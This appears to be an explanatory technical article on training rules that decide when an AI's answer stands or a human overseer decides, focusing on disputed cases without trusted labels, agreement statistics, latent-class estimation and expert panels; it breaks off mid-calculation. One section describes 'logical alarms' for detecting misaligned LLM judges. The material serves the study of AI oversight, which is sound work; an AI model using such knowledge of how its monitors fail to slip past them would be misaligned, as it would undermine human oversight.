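# Training a deferral rule when no trusted labels exist for the disputed cases

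## How a deferral rule is trained and which labels it needs

A deferral rule is a function that determines, case by case, whether an AI system's answer stands or an overseer decides instead. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or a weaker model. Hospitals and banks can use such rules because they have more cases than their staff can review, and some of those cases are too serious to leave to software. Machine-learning researchers call fitting the rule to past cases "learning to defer". Their standard methods assume that somebody knows the correct answer to each past case.

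*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the set-up with chest X-rays. A model and a radiologist can each judge from a scan whether the patient has pneumonia. When their answers differ, the case is disputed, and the hospital has to act on one answer. The deferral rule usually has to choose between them before the radiologist has looked at the scan, because the rule is partly meant to save the radiologist's time. It therefore has to predict from the scan alone which of the two is more likely to be right.

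### Deferring when the model is unsure

The oldest method does not take the radiologist into account. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow, who proposed it in 1957 for character recognition. Under Chow's rule, the model answers if its most likely class is probable enough and otherwise rejects the case. Suppose a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, so that c = 0.2, as in the worked example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). The model then answers "pneumonia" at any probability of pneumonia above 0.8, whether 0.88 or 0.96, answers "no pneumonia" below 0.2, and rejects everything in between.

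The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* describes a model that produces a probability of cancer and a measure of its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the model's decision on whether to recall the woman was final; otherwise, two radiologists read the scan. In a retrospective test on 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women in the Dutch screening programme, this reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% with recall and detection rates comparable to standard practice, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025). RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the study, quotes one of the researchers as saying "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist ever looking at the scan.

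Such a rule contains no information about which scans radiologists read badly, but it does not always need any. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) analysed the same problem for a small model that can pass its inputs to a larger one. They proved that confidence alone does as well as the best possible rule if the second model's error rate is the same on every input. It can go wrong if the second model is a specialist, good on some inputs and poor on others, because the first model then defers many uncertain cases that the specialist handles even worse.

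### Modelling the overseer's errors as well

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which considers the expert's accuracy as well as the model's confidence. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the rare kind without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those patients to the doctor because the model's confidence is low. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

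Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. The overseer was a second classifier with access to one extra fact about each defendant. In one version, they flipped its answers 30% of the time for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two still beat either alone by deferring more often on older defendants, for whom the overseer was reliable. A model with an ordinary reject option gained much less. They simulated their overseers because data on real decisions were hard to get and to evaluate, and much of the later work also uses simulated overseers.

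Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the method to any number of classes and gave it the form that most later papers use. The training data are triples (x, y, m): an input x such as a scan, its correct answer y, and the overseer's answer m. Write h(x) for the AI's answer, let r(x) equal 1 if the rule defers and 0 if it does not, and let I(...) equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The system loss is the average, over all cases, of

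(1 − r(x)) · I(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) · ( I(m ≠ y) + c )

An error adds 1 to the loss, whoever makes it. Deferring adds c for the overseer's time, so when c = 0.05, avoiding one error is worth twenty consultations.

The best possible rule follows by comparing the two options on a single input. If the AI's answer stands, the expected loss is 1 − P(h(x) = y | x), the chance that the AI is wrong. If the case goes to the overseer, it is 1 − P(m = y | x) + c. Deferring is the cheaper option when

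P(m = y | x) − c > P(h(x) = y | x)

that is, when the overseer's chance of being right, less the cost of asking, exceeds the AI's. Take c = 0.05. On a scan where the AI is right with probability 0.60 and the radiologist with probability 0.55, the AI's answer should stand, though a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have rejected it. On a scan where the figures are 0.92 and 0.99, the rule defers, although the AI is confident. Jitkrittum and colleagues also worked out the price of a wrong choice: it equals the gap between the two sides of the inequality. Misrouting a near-tie costs almost nothing, and the expensive mistakes lie where one party is much better than the other.

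The formula has hardly changed since. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same loss and the same best rule, for the now common case where the AI is too expensive to retrain and only the rule can be trained. The paper proposes a new way to estimate the rule, but the target is still an expectation over the true distribution of y.

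### Where the correct answer enters the training

Researchers train on a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the system loss, rather than minimising the system loss directly. The system loss counts errors, so a small change to the network's parameters usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. A surrogate is consistent if the function that minimises it among all possible functions also minimises the system loss.

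Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate shows where y comes in. Their network has one output for each possible answer and one more for "defer", and a softmax turns the outputs into shares that add up to 1. With s(k | x) for the share of option k, the loss on one triple is

−log s(y | x) − I(m = y) · log s(defer | x)

The first term pushes up the share of the correct answer. The second pushes up the share of "defer", but only on cases where the overseer was right. So y is both the answer the AI should learn and the standard for marking the overseer. When the loss is at its minimum, the share of "defer" is P(m = y | x) divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and the share of each answer k is P(y = k | x) divided by the same number. Suppose a scan shows pneumonia with probability 0.70 and the radiologist is right on such scans with probability 0.90. The shares are then about 0.37 for "pneumonia", 0.16 for "no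 pneumonia" and 0.47 for "defer". Picking the largest share reproduces the best rule when there is no penalty for asking the overseer.

As Mozannar and colleagues stress, consistency holds only for a search over all functions, and real training searches a limited family. They proved that for linear models no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a good pair of classifier and rule, even when a perfect pair exists, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Consistency also requires the y in the data to be the true y, a condition that usually goes unmentioned because the proofs assume it. A consistent surrogate trained on wrong answers converges on the best rule for those wrong answers, unless the training corrects for the noise.

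The dependence on y is even clearer when the AI is fixed. One method tested by Jitkrittum and colleagues trains a small model to predict I(m = y) − I(h(x) = y). This target is +1 if only the overseer is right, −1 if only the AI is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The rule defers when the prediction exceeds c. When the overseer and the AI give the same answer, the target is 0 whatever y is, so only the labels on disputed cases can affect it.

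### Three different shortages

Papers on learning to defer often complain of missing data, and they mean different things by it.

Sometimes the overseer's answers are missing. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of online payments, where analysts might review 5% of purchases, leaving the rest with no m. Mozannar and Sontag had earlier trained a model on crowdworkers' answers for a few thousand small photographs of animals and vehicles to predict when a typical worker errs, then used its predictions in place of the missing answers for 50,000 others. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for a method that compared confidence scores. Leitão and colleagues object that this works only if the reviewed cases resemble the unreviewed ones, and in fraud detection they do not, because analysts see the purchases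 the model was unsure about. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) generates the missing labels for ten artificial experts from as few as two examples per class. Both methods use examples where y is known to learn to predict whether the overseer was right.

Labels can also be scarce because they are expensive, even when someone trustworthy can supply them. A biopsy will usually settle whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, but no hospital can take one from every patient. Mozannar and colleagues cite the expense of collecting both human answers and true labels as a reason to prefer simple models, which need fewer examples. Another option is active learning, in which the algorithm picks the few cases most worth paying to label. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that the theory generally assumes label and cost information is either given or can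 be collected without a budget limit, and tries to reduce queries to the experts during training. Even a few hundred good labels can still be used to train and test a rule.

The third shortage, which is the subject here, is that for some cases no one can supply a trusted label, meaning an answer that deserves to count as correct on grounds independent of both the AI and the overseer. For example, a model reads a faint opacity as pneumonia and the radiologist does not. The patient takes antibiotics as a precaution and recovers, as would probably have happened either way, and no later test settles the matter. A larger budget does not help, because it can only add the opinions of more radiologists.

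### Why it falls on disputed cases

In practice, y tends to come from the overseer or from people much like the overseer. Mozannar and Sontag ran experiments on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays whose training labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports. The labels in its smaller validation set are the consensus of three radiologists. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that their gold standard is what expert radiologists see in the image. This did not harm their experiment, because their simulated overseer took the label as given and then made errors at a set rate. A real radiologist acting as overseer would belong to the same profession as the people whose judgments supply the labels, and may be one of them.

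In the extreme case, the overseer's own answers serve as the labels, so y = m on every case and P(m = y | x) is 1 everywhere. The best rule is then to defer when 1 − c > P(h(x) = m | x). This is Chow's rule again, with "the AI is right" replaced by "the AI agrees with the radiologist". Madras and colleagues had proved that learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection whenever the overseer's loss is constant, and labels copied from the overseer make that loss zero on every case. Let q(x) be the probability that the AI is right, given that case x is disputed. Under these labels q(x) is 0 for every x, however good the AI is. Testing on the same labels would not expose the mistake, since a system that always defers would score 100%.

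Labels supplied by one of the two parties do little damage to the deferral choice on undisputed cases, because either party's answer leads to the same action. The harm occurs on disputed cases, where that party's own answers are used to judge which party is right.

Using labels from other people reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mozannar and colleagues insist that y and m are different even if both come from humans. They suggest using a consensus of three or more radiologists for y and a single radiologist who took no part in that consensus for m. They could not always do this in their own benchmark. For the hate-speech and chest X-ray data, the label was the consensus of several annotators, and the "overseer" was one annotation drawn at random from the same pool. This overlap makes the overseer look more accurate. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins,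 and the majority answer becomes the label. Each person then matches the label 75% of the time, because they differ from it only when both of the others give the opposite answer. Even if the overseer is kept out of the consensus, radiologists may share the same errors. If most of them overlook a certain sign, the consensus will record the AI's correct answer as a mistake.

Leitão and colleagues list "ground-truth labels that are independent from said humans" among the often unfeasible requirements of learning to defer. Their paper focuses on other obstacles, such as limited staff and changing data, and offers no way to meet this requirement. The labels must also be independent of the AI. If they came from the AI, it would be right by definition, and a rule trained on them would never defer.

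## What agreement and disagreement can show without an answer key

Even if a hospital has never settled a disputed scan, it can count how often the AI and a radiologist disagreed about scans they both read, and which kinds of scan they disagreed about. The best deferral rule compares the overseer's chance of being right with the AI's, and those counts supply one part of the comparison.

### Why agreed cases cancel

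Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows pneumonia. Let d(x) be the probability that the AI and the overseer give different answers on input x. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. When they differ, exactly one of them is right: the AI with probability q(x), the overseer with probability 1 − q(x). With a(x) for the chance that they agree and are both right,

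P(h(x) = y | x) = a(x) + d(x) · q(x)

P(m = y | x) = a(x) + d(x) · (1 − q(x))

Subtracting the AI's line from the overseer's removes a(x) and leaves the overseer's advantage:

P(m = y | x) − P(h(x) = y | x) = d(x) · (1 − 2q(x))

The rule should defer when the overseer's expected gain in accuracy over the AI exceeds c, the cost of asking. Suppose the AI and the overseer disagree on 20% of blurred scans, and in those disputes the AI is right 30% of the time and the overseer 70%. Deferring on blurred scans then raises expected accuracy by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08, enough to justify a cost of 0.05. If the hospital already has both answers, the cost no longer affects the choice, and the overseer's answer is the better choice whenever q(x), the probability that the AI is right in a dispute, is below one half.

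The hospital can estimate d(x) from its records without any labels, and sometimes that is enough to rule out consulting the overseer. Since 1 − 2q(x) is never more than 1, the advantage is never more than d(x). If the two parties differ on fewer than 5% of scans of some kind, the advantage is too small to justify the 0.05 penalty for consulting the overseer on scans of that kind, whichever party is usually right.

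Everywhere else the choice depends on q(x), which trusted labels on agreed cases don't measure. Those labels can still help indirectly, because a model trained on agreed scans may learn what pneumonia looks like and then judge the disputed ones. But that works only if what it learned carries over to the disputed scans, which are likely to be harder.

The cancellation holds for any measure that adds up penalties for errors case by case. A hospital could penalize a missed pneumonia ten times as heavily as a false alarm, and both parties would still receive the same penalty on every agreed case. The cancellation fails for the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by the number of "yes" answers given plus the number of true "yes" cases. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) describes two classifiers that differ on three items out of ten.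 One answers "yes" to all three and the other answers "no". Only one of the three is truly a "yes", so the classifier that answered "no" is more accurate. Four of the ten items are truly "yes". Suppose both classifiers also answer "yes" on three of the agreed items. If those shared answers are all right, the more accurate classifier also has the higher F1 score, 0.86 against 0.80. If they are all wrong, it has the lower score, 0 against 0.20. A team that ranks the parties by F1 may therefore need labels for agreed cases too.

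With three or more possible answers, both parties to a dispute may be wrong. For example, the AI may diagnose heart failure and the radiologist pneumonia when the patient has a tumour. Let o(x) be the probability that the overseer is right in a dispute. The overseer's advantage becomes d(x) · (o(x) − q(x)), where o(x) and q(x) may add up to less than 1. Cases where the two agree still cancel out, but the AI no longer has to be right in more than half of disputes to be the better choice. If the AI is right in 40% of disputes and the overseer in 35%, it is better to follow the AI. Both are wrong in the remaining 25%, where only another opinion could help. Evidence that the AI was wrong therefore no longer shows that the overseer was right.

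### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose that a hospital has records of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, 150 of them disputed, and that both parties were right in 800 of the 850 agreed cases. Nobody at the hospital knows the 800 figure, but it affects both parties' accuracy equally.

In World 1, the AI was right in 90 of the 150 disputes, so its accuracy is 89% and the overseer's is 86%. In World 2, the AI was right in 60, so its accuracy is 86% and the overseer's is 89%. Every recorded answer is the same in both worlds, but a hospital that has to pick one party for all cases should pick the AI in World 1 and the overseer in World 2. The wrong pick lowers its accuracy by 3 percentage points.

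The construction works for any set of records. Reversing any list of correct answers on every disputed case changes each q(x) to 1 − q(x) but leaves the recorded answers unchanged. A method that uses only the recorded answers must therefore give the same result for both lists, and if it names one party as better, it will be wrong for one of the lists. Adding the scans to the data doesn't help unless somebody also knows or assumes something about how scans relate to disease.

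Statisticians call a quantity like q(x) non-identifiable from such records. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes identification, which concerns whether two different values could produce the same distribution of data, from estimation, which concerns how precisely a finite sample determines an identified value. A million more cases would give the hospital a very precise disagreement rate but would not help it tell World 1 from World 2. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) contains a similar proof about reviewers of differing ideologies who rate written notes. Two sets of true qualities that rank a pair of notes in opposite orders can produce identical ratings, so no formula that uses only the ratings can reliably determine which note is better.

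A common shortcut is to train a "check" model and count every disagreement with it as an error by the model under test. With the overseer as the check, the AI would score 85% in both worlds. In World 1, that estimate counts 90 disputes that the AI got right as errors and misses the 50 errors that both parties made, and these two mistakes partly offset each other. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a check model can repeat the mistakes of the model it checks, which makes the estimated accuracy too high. Its method instead trains a group of check models and encourages them to disagree with the original model wherever the group has already flagged an error. On one image collection, iWildCam, this reduced the error of the accuracy estimate by at least 70% compared with existing methods. However,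 the check models learn from a labelled training set, and the method's guarantee requires them to be either right or divided among themselves on most of the errors not yet flagged.

The records do show a limit on how much a deferral rule could gain. Headroom is the most accuracy that perfect routing could add over always using the better single party. Perfect routing would get all 150 disputes right, for 950 correct answers out of 1,000. The better party alone gets 890, so the headroom is 6 points in either world. In general, headroom is the share of all cases in which the better party loses a dispute. The better party loses at most half of the disputes, so headroom is at most half the disagreement rate, or 7.5 points here. If the two parties disagreed on only 2% of cases, a deferral rule could add at most one point, and the hospital might reasonably decide not to train one.

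A real rule can use the headroom only if the inputs distinguish one dispute from another. If q(x) is 0.6 on every disputed scan, always using the AI is the best policy and the rule adds nothing. Suppose instead that half of the disputed scans come from a portable machine, and in World 1 the AI is right on 25 of those 75 and on 65 of the other 75. A rule that gives the portable scans to the overseer and the rest to the AI decides 115 disputes correctly, compared with 90 for the AI alone, a gain of 2.5 points. In World 2, where the correct answer to every dispute is reversed, the same rule decides only 35 correctly. The overseer alone would decide 90 correctly, so the rule loses 5.5 points.

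### What logic alone can exclude

Recorded answers can rule out some claims about accuracy even when the correct answers are unknown. If the AI and the overseer differ on 15% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 15%, so they can't both be more than 92.5% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) develops this kind of reasoning into what he calls a logic of unsupervised evaluation in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. He uses only the counts of each judge's answers to work out which scores are possible, where a judge is any person or model that answers the questions.

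His small example is a test of ten yes-or-no questions. An evaluation consists of three numbers: how many questions have "yes" as the correct answer, how many of those the judge gets right, and how many of the "no" questions the judge gets right. Before the judge answers, 286 combinations are possible. If the judge answers "yes" four times and "no" six times, at most four "yes" answers and six "no" answers can be right, which leaves 210 combinations.

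The numbers must also be consistent with each other. Suppose somebody claims that "yes" is the correct answer to seven questions, and that the judge was right on three of its "yes" answers and one of its "no" answers. Then the judge wrongly answered "no" to five of the seven "yes" questions, so at most two of its "yes" answers can be right, and the claim is impossible. Corrada-Emmanuel writes these constraints as linear equations that hold for every test. They reduce the 210 combinations to 35, one for each way of choosing how many of the four "yes" answers and how many of the six "no" answers were right. These 35 still include every total score from 0 to 10.

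The exclusions become useful when two judges must meet a standard at the same time. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, had three language models mark another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems as right or wrong. Each marker had to judge correctly more than half of the truly wrong answers and more than half of the truly right ones. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as wrong, so it could meet the standard only if fewer than 54 were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as right, so it could meet the standard only if fewer than 94 were right, which means more than 187 were wrong. Both conditions can't be true, so at least one of the two markers must have failed. This can be shown without solving any of the arithmetic problems. The alarm checks every possible number of right and wrong answers, and goes off if none of them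 would let all the judges meet the standard.

The same calculation shows why the alarm doesn't identify which model failed. If fewer than 54 answers were wrong, GPT-4 Turbo failed and Mistral Large may have done well. If more than 187 were wrong, Mistral Large failed and GPT-4 Turbo may have done well. The true number was 237, of which Mistral Large caught 26. GPT-4 Turbo caught 211, but it accepted only 21 of the 44 right answers, so it narrowly failed too.

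The alarm can also be much too lenient. Corrada-Emmanuel tried it on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two chatbot replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judges were GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors, who voted as a group. GPT-4 declared three ties and the authors declared ten. There are 351 ways to divide the 25 correct answers among the three options, and under none of them could both judges exceed 46% accuracy on every option, so requiring more than that raised the alarm. A requirement of 40% would have raised no alarm, even though GPT-4's accuracy on ties, measured against the votes of human experts, was only about 14% by Corrada-Emmanuel's figures.

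Judges who agree on a wrong answer trigger no alarm. In a companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel adds that the logic treats a human answer key as one more set of answers. If two models are compatible with each other but not with the key, either the models or the key may be wrong. Similarly, the hospital's 150 disputes prove that somebody is making mistakes, but World 1 and World 2 remain equally possible.

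### Counting unknowns as judges are added

Statisticians try to learn more by adding judges and assuming that their errors are conditionally independent. This means that once the true answer is fixed, one judge's errors don't help predict another's. For example, if a patient has pneumonia, one radiologist's missing it must not make another more likely to miss it.

Two judges' answers to yes-or-no questions are not enough on their own to determine how accurate each judge is. The answers can form four patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers. Even under conditional independence, there are five unknowns: the share of cases that are truly "yes", each judge's accuracy on the true "yes" cases (sensitivity), and each judge's accuracy on the true "no" cases (specificity). Allowing the judges' errors to be linked adds more unknowns.

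| Set-up | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns with conditional independence | Unknowns if errors may be linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Three judges, one population | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |

With only the AI and the overseer, then, even conditional independence is not enough. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* includes a proof that the two-judge model is not identified in general. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, supplies the missing information with prior beliefs about the unknowns. In his example, two classifiers label 150 cases and differ on ten, and his method estimates the main classifier's accuracy at 93.9%. But he based his beliefs about both classifiers on their scores in earlier tests with labels. When the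 data provide fewer numbers than there are unknowns, the result depends on such beliefs however many cases he collects.

A second population can replace the prior beliefs. Evans credits Hui and Walter with showing in 1980 that applying two imperfect diagnostic tests to two groups of patients with different rates of disease provides enough information to estimate the tests' error rates and the disease rate in each group. In the extreme case where hardly anyone in one group is ill, nearly all the positive results there are false alarms, so each test's false-alarm rate can be estimated from that group. With those rates known, the other group's results can be used to estimate how often each test detects the disease.

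The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups. Evans considers that reasonable and compares a classifier to a home pregnancy test, whose accuracy should not change much from one set of users to another. The comparison is less convincing for chest X-rays, because a hospital with more pneumonia cases may also see more advanced ones, which are easier to spot. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI judges, whose error rates can depend on the material they read, so a rate measured on one system's output may not hold for another's. In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) give explicit formulas for the two-population case and note that these have no valid solution for some tables of counts. When only one population is available, they split it in two by clustering. This makes the assumption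 of equal error rates harder to defend, since the features that separate the clusters may also make cases easier or harder.

With three judges, one population is enough to estimate how accurate each judge is. Dawid and Skene worked on this problem in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients from their charts. Statisticians call the approach latent-class estimation, because it treats the true answer as a hidden class that explains the patterns of agreement. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, set out the usual procedure. It starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and scores each judge against that guess. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger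 (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this by calculating the accuracies directly from how the judges' answers vary together.

### Recovering three accuracies from three agreement rates

The calculation is short if each judge is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" cases. Let judges A, B and C be right with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. Under conditional independence, A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong:

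agreement of A and B = p_A · p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

Let s = 2p − 1 for each judge, so that s is 0 for somebody tossing a coin and 1 for somebody who is always right. The formula then simplifies to

2 × agreement − 1 = s_A · s_B

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are

s_A · s_B = 0.48, s_A · s_C = 0.32, s_B · s_C = 0.24

Multiplying the two products that contain s_A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives s_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so s_A = 0.8. Then s_B = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and s_C = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. This gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 without using an answer key.

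The square root also has a negative solution, s_A = −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and exactly the same agreement rates. This is the same reversal as in World 1 and World 2, but applied to every case. Jaffe and colleagues rule out the negative solution by assuming that more than half of the judges do better than chance. That assumption is easy to accept for radiologists reading ordinary scans, but harder to accept for a kind of scan that misleads most of them.

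They also handle judges whose accuracy differs between "yes" and "no" cases, using statistics on triples of judges as well as pairs. They prove that when there are more than two possible answers, the averages and pairwise statistics from a standard yes-or-no breakdown don't in general determine every type of error each judge makes.

### When judges share errors

Suppose the three accuracies are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but A and B make more of their mistakes on the same cases, perhaps because they trained at the same hospital. They are now both wrong on 7% of cases, compared with 2% under independence. They therefore agree on 84% of cases instead of 74%, while their agreement with C stays the same. The method now calculates s_A · s_B as 0.68 and returns accuracies of about 0.98, 0.86 and 0.67.

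All three numbers look plausible, but the method overestimates the accuracy of A and B because it treats their extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, and it underestimates C's accuracy because C disagrees with them.

The consequences are worse when the outsider is the best judge. Suppose two radiologists are each right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and the radiologists' shared errors again make them agree on 84% of cases. The AI's errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with each of them on 71%. The same calculation estimates the radiologists' accuracy at 91% and the AI's at 75%, which reverses the true order.

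The important cases for a deferral rule are those where the AI disagrees with both radiologists. The radiologists are both wrong on 12% of cases and both right on 72%. So the AI is right when both are wrong on 0.85 × 0.12 = 10.2% of all cases, and wrong when both are right on 0.15 × 0.72 = 10.8%. Its true chance of being right in such a dispute is 49%, but the estimated accuracies and the independence assumption give 3%. A rule trained on that estimate would side with the radiologists almost every time.

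Jung and Lease tested label-free scoring on ten classifiers that had judged the relevance of search results, and compared the estimated scores with scores based on expert labels. The two correlated well on three of four measures. Jung and Lease also describe earlier work by Soboroff and colleagues, who scored search engines without human judgments. Those scores tracked the human-based ones overall but were less reliable for the best systems. Jung and Lease don't give the reason, but the best systems may have found relevant documents that the others missed.

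With three judges, the data usually can't show that the conditional independence assumption has failed. There are seven numbers and seven unknowns, so the model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. Slote and Lee write that a goodness-of-fit test can easily check conditional independence, but with three judges the only sign of failure is an impossible value in the solution, such as an accuracy above 100%. A fourth judge would help, because four judges supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns. But a mistake common to all four could still go undetected, because the model would score their shared answer as correct.

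Evans advises choosing judges that work on different principles, so that they don't err for the same reasons. Asking one language model the same question many times goes against this advice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that conditional independence failed for every model and prompt tested on a public benchmark. In a balanced version of the data, ten ratings from one model carried as much information as one to two independent ratings, and the standard latent-class model underestimated the error rates. Different models also share errors, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

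*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if the models' errors may be linked in any way, any share of truly "yes" cases from 0% to 100% fits the data, however many models answer. The proof uses a scenario in which the models produce the same mix of answers whether the truth is "yes" or "no". Assuming that true "yes" cases are at least as likely to get "yes" answers as true "no" cases doesn't help, because that scenario satisfies the assumption too.

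Outside knowledge of a judge's accuracy does help, even if it only sets a minimum. Suppose a model answers "yes" on 30% of cases, and separate tests have shown that it is right on at least 80% of true "yes" cases and at least 80% of true "no" cases. The true share of "yes" cases must then lie between 12.5% and 37.5%, regardless of how the model's errors are related to other judges' errors.

The same reasoning limits q in the hospital's 150 disputes. If outside evidence showed that the AI is at least 90% accurate on cases like these, it could have made at most 100 errors in the 1,000 cases. It would then have been right in at least 50 of the disputes, so its average q would be at least one third. Evidence about accuracy alone would show that the AI is the better default only if it put the AI's accuracy above 92.5%, which is higher than its accuracy in either world.

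## Sending disputed cases to an independent expert panel

A hospital that cannot tell World 1 from World 2 can ask other radiologists to judge some of its 150 disputed scans. Their verdict is a proxy label, a fallible substitute for a trusted one, because they may make the same mistakes as the overseer. Medical researchers often use such panels. When no single test can settle whether a patient has heart failure, for example, they show the patient's records to a group of experts and treat the group's diagnosis as correct. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies and found 17 ways of reaching a verdict, with little evidence about which works best.

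### How to run the panel

The hospital should pick the panel's cases at random from the disputed ones. If doctors choose them, they will tend to pick the ones that worried them, and the AI may do better or worse on those than on the rest. In 22 of the 81 studies, the full panel saw only some of the patients, mostly those whom individual members had found hard to diagnose. Three of the 22 used a rule fixed in advance, and two of those three sent the panel the patients on whom the tests under study disagreed, which is also the right selection for a deferral rule.

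Panel members should not know which answer came from the AI, because some will trust software too much and others too little. Diagnostic researchers call a similar problem incorporation bias. A panel that sees the result of the test under study may give it too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Bertens and colleagues found 53 studies that reported what the panel could see. In 32 of them the researchers withheld some results, and in 23 of those they withheld the result of the test they were evaluating.

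Withholding information can also make the panel's diagnosis worse. In two studies, the panel therefore diagnosed each patient twice, first without the test result and then with it. A hospital could do the same with disputed scans. Each expert would read the scan and write down a diagnosis, then see the two competing answers in random order, without names and in the same format, and choose between them. If experts often change their minds at the second step, the hospital should check whether they noticed something they had missed or were merely swayed by the answers.

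The experts should have taken no part in the original decisions. A radiologist who made one of the disputed readings has already taken a side, and close colleagues may have learned to read scans the same way. It also helps to include another specialty, such as a lung physician who knows the patient's blood results as well as the scan. Of the 61 studies that described their members' expertise, 37 drew on more than one field. Most panels were small. Of the 63 studies that gave a panel size, 29 used two members and 18 used three. A two-member panel has no majority when its members disagree, and Bertens and colleagues consider three or fewer members a low number for patients who are hard to diagnose.

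Each member should give a verdict before any discussion. Researchers more often had the panel decide in a meeting (51 studies) than combined separate verdicts (17), although members of some panels that met had first assessed the patients alone. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let a confident senior colleague sway the others, and unless members record separate verdicts first, a two-to-one split later looks the same as a unanimous decision. Researchers can also check whether a different panel would have reached the same result. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the tube between the ear and the throat, divided six experts into two panels and gave both the same 20 patients.

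The experts must be allowed to answer "cannot tell", or they will guess and the hospital will treat their guesses as knowledge. Giving unclear cases a default answer is no better, because it favours whichever party tends to give that answer. If the AI reads faint opacities as pneumonia and the overseer does not, a default of "no pneumonia" counts the overseer as right on every doubtful scan. Researchers used such a default in one heart study of 206 patients, counting the disease as absent when the panel could not agree. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models report the news, fact-checkers marked a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, so ambiguous claims counted as true.

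Some cases remain doubtful even in mathematics, where a proof is supposed to be right or wrong. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the organisers of First Proof, an experiment with AI-written proofs, found some solutions nearly impossible to check. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who spent two days grading such proofs and still could not settle on exact final scores, because some proofs had flaws on the border between minor and serious.

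The hospital should report the undecided cases rather than drop them. Suppose a panel judges 93 disputes, sides with the AI in 45 and with the overseer in 28, and cannot tell in 20. The AI's share is 62% of the decided cases, but it could be from 48% to 70% of all 93, depending on who was right in the undecided ones.

Finally, panel members should record their reasons. Anyone with access to the records can check a reason such as "the same shadow is on last year's scan", whereas a verdict alone only adds another opinion. Medical studies have documented their panels poorly. Only 29 of the 81 explained how the panel handled disagreements, most often by discussion (13) or by calling in another expert (10), and 67 left out key information about the panel. *The LEADING guideline* has since set reporting standards for expert-panel diagnoses.

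### How many disputes the panel must judge

Suppose World 1 is the real one, so the AI is right in 60% of disputes, and suppose the panel never errs. If the panel sides with the AI in a share p of n cases, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. To exclude 50% when p is 60%, that margin must be smaller than 0.1, which requires

n > 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² = 92.2

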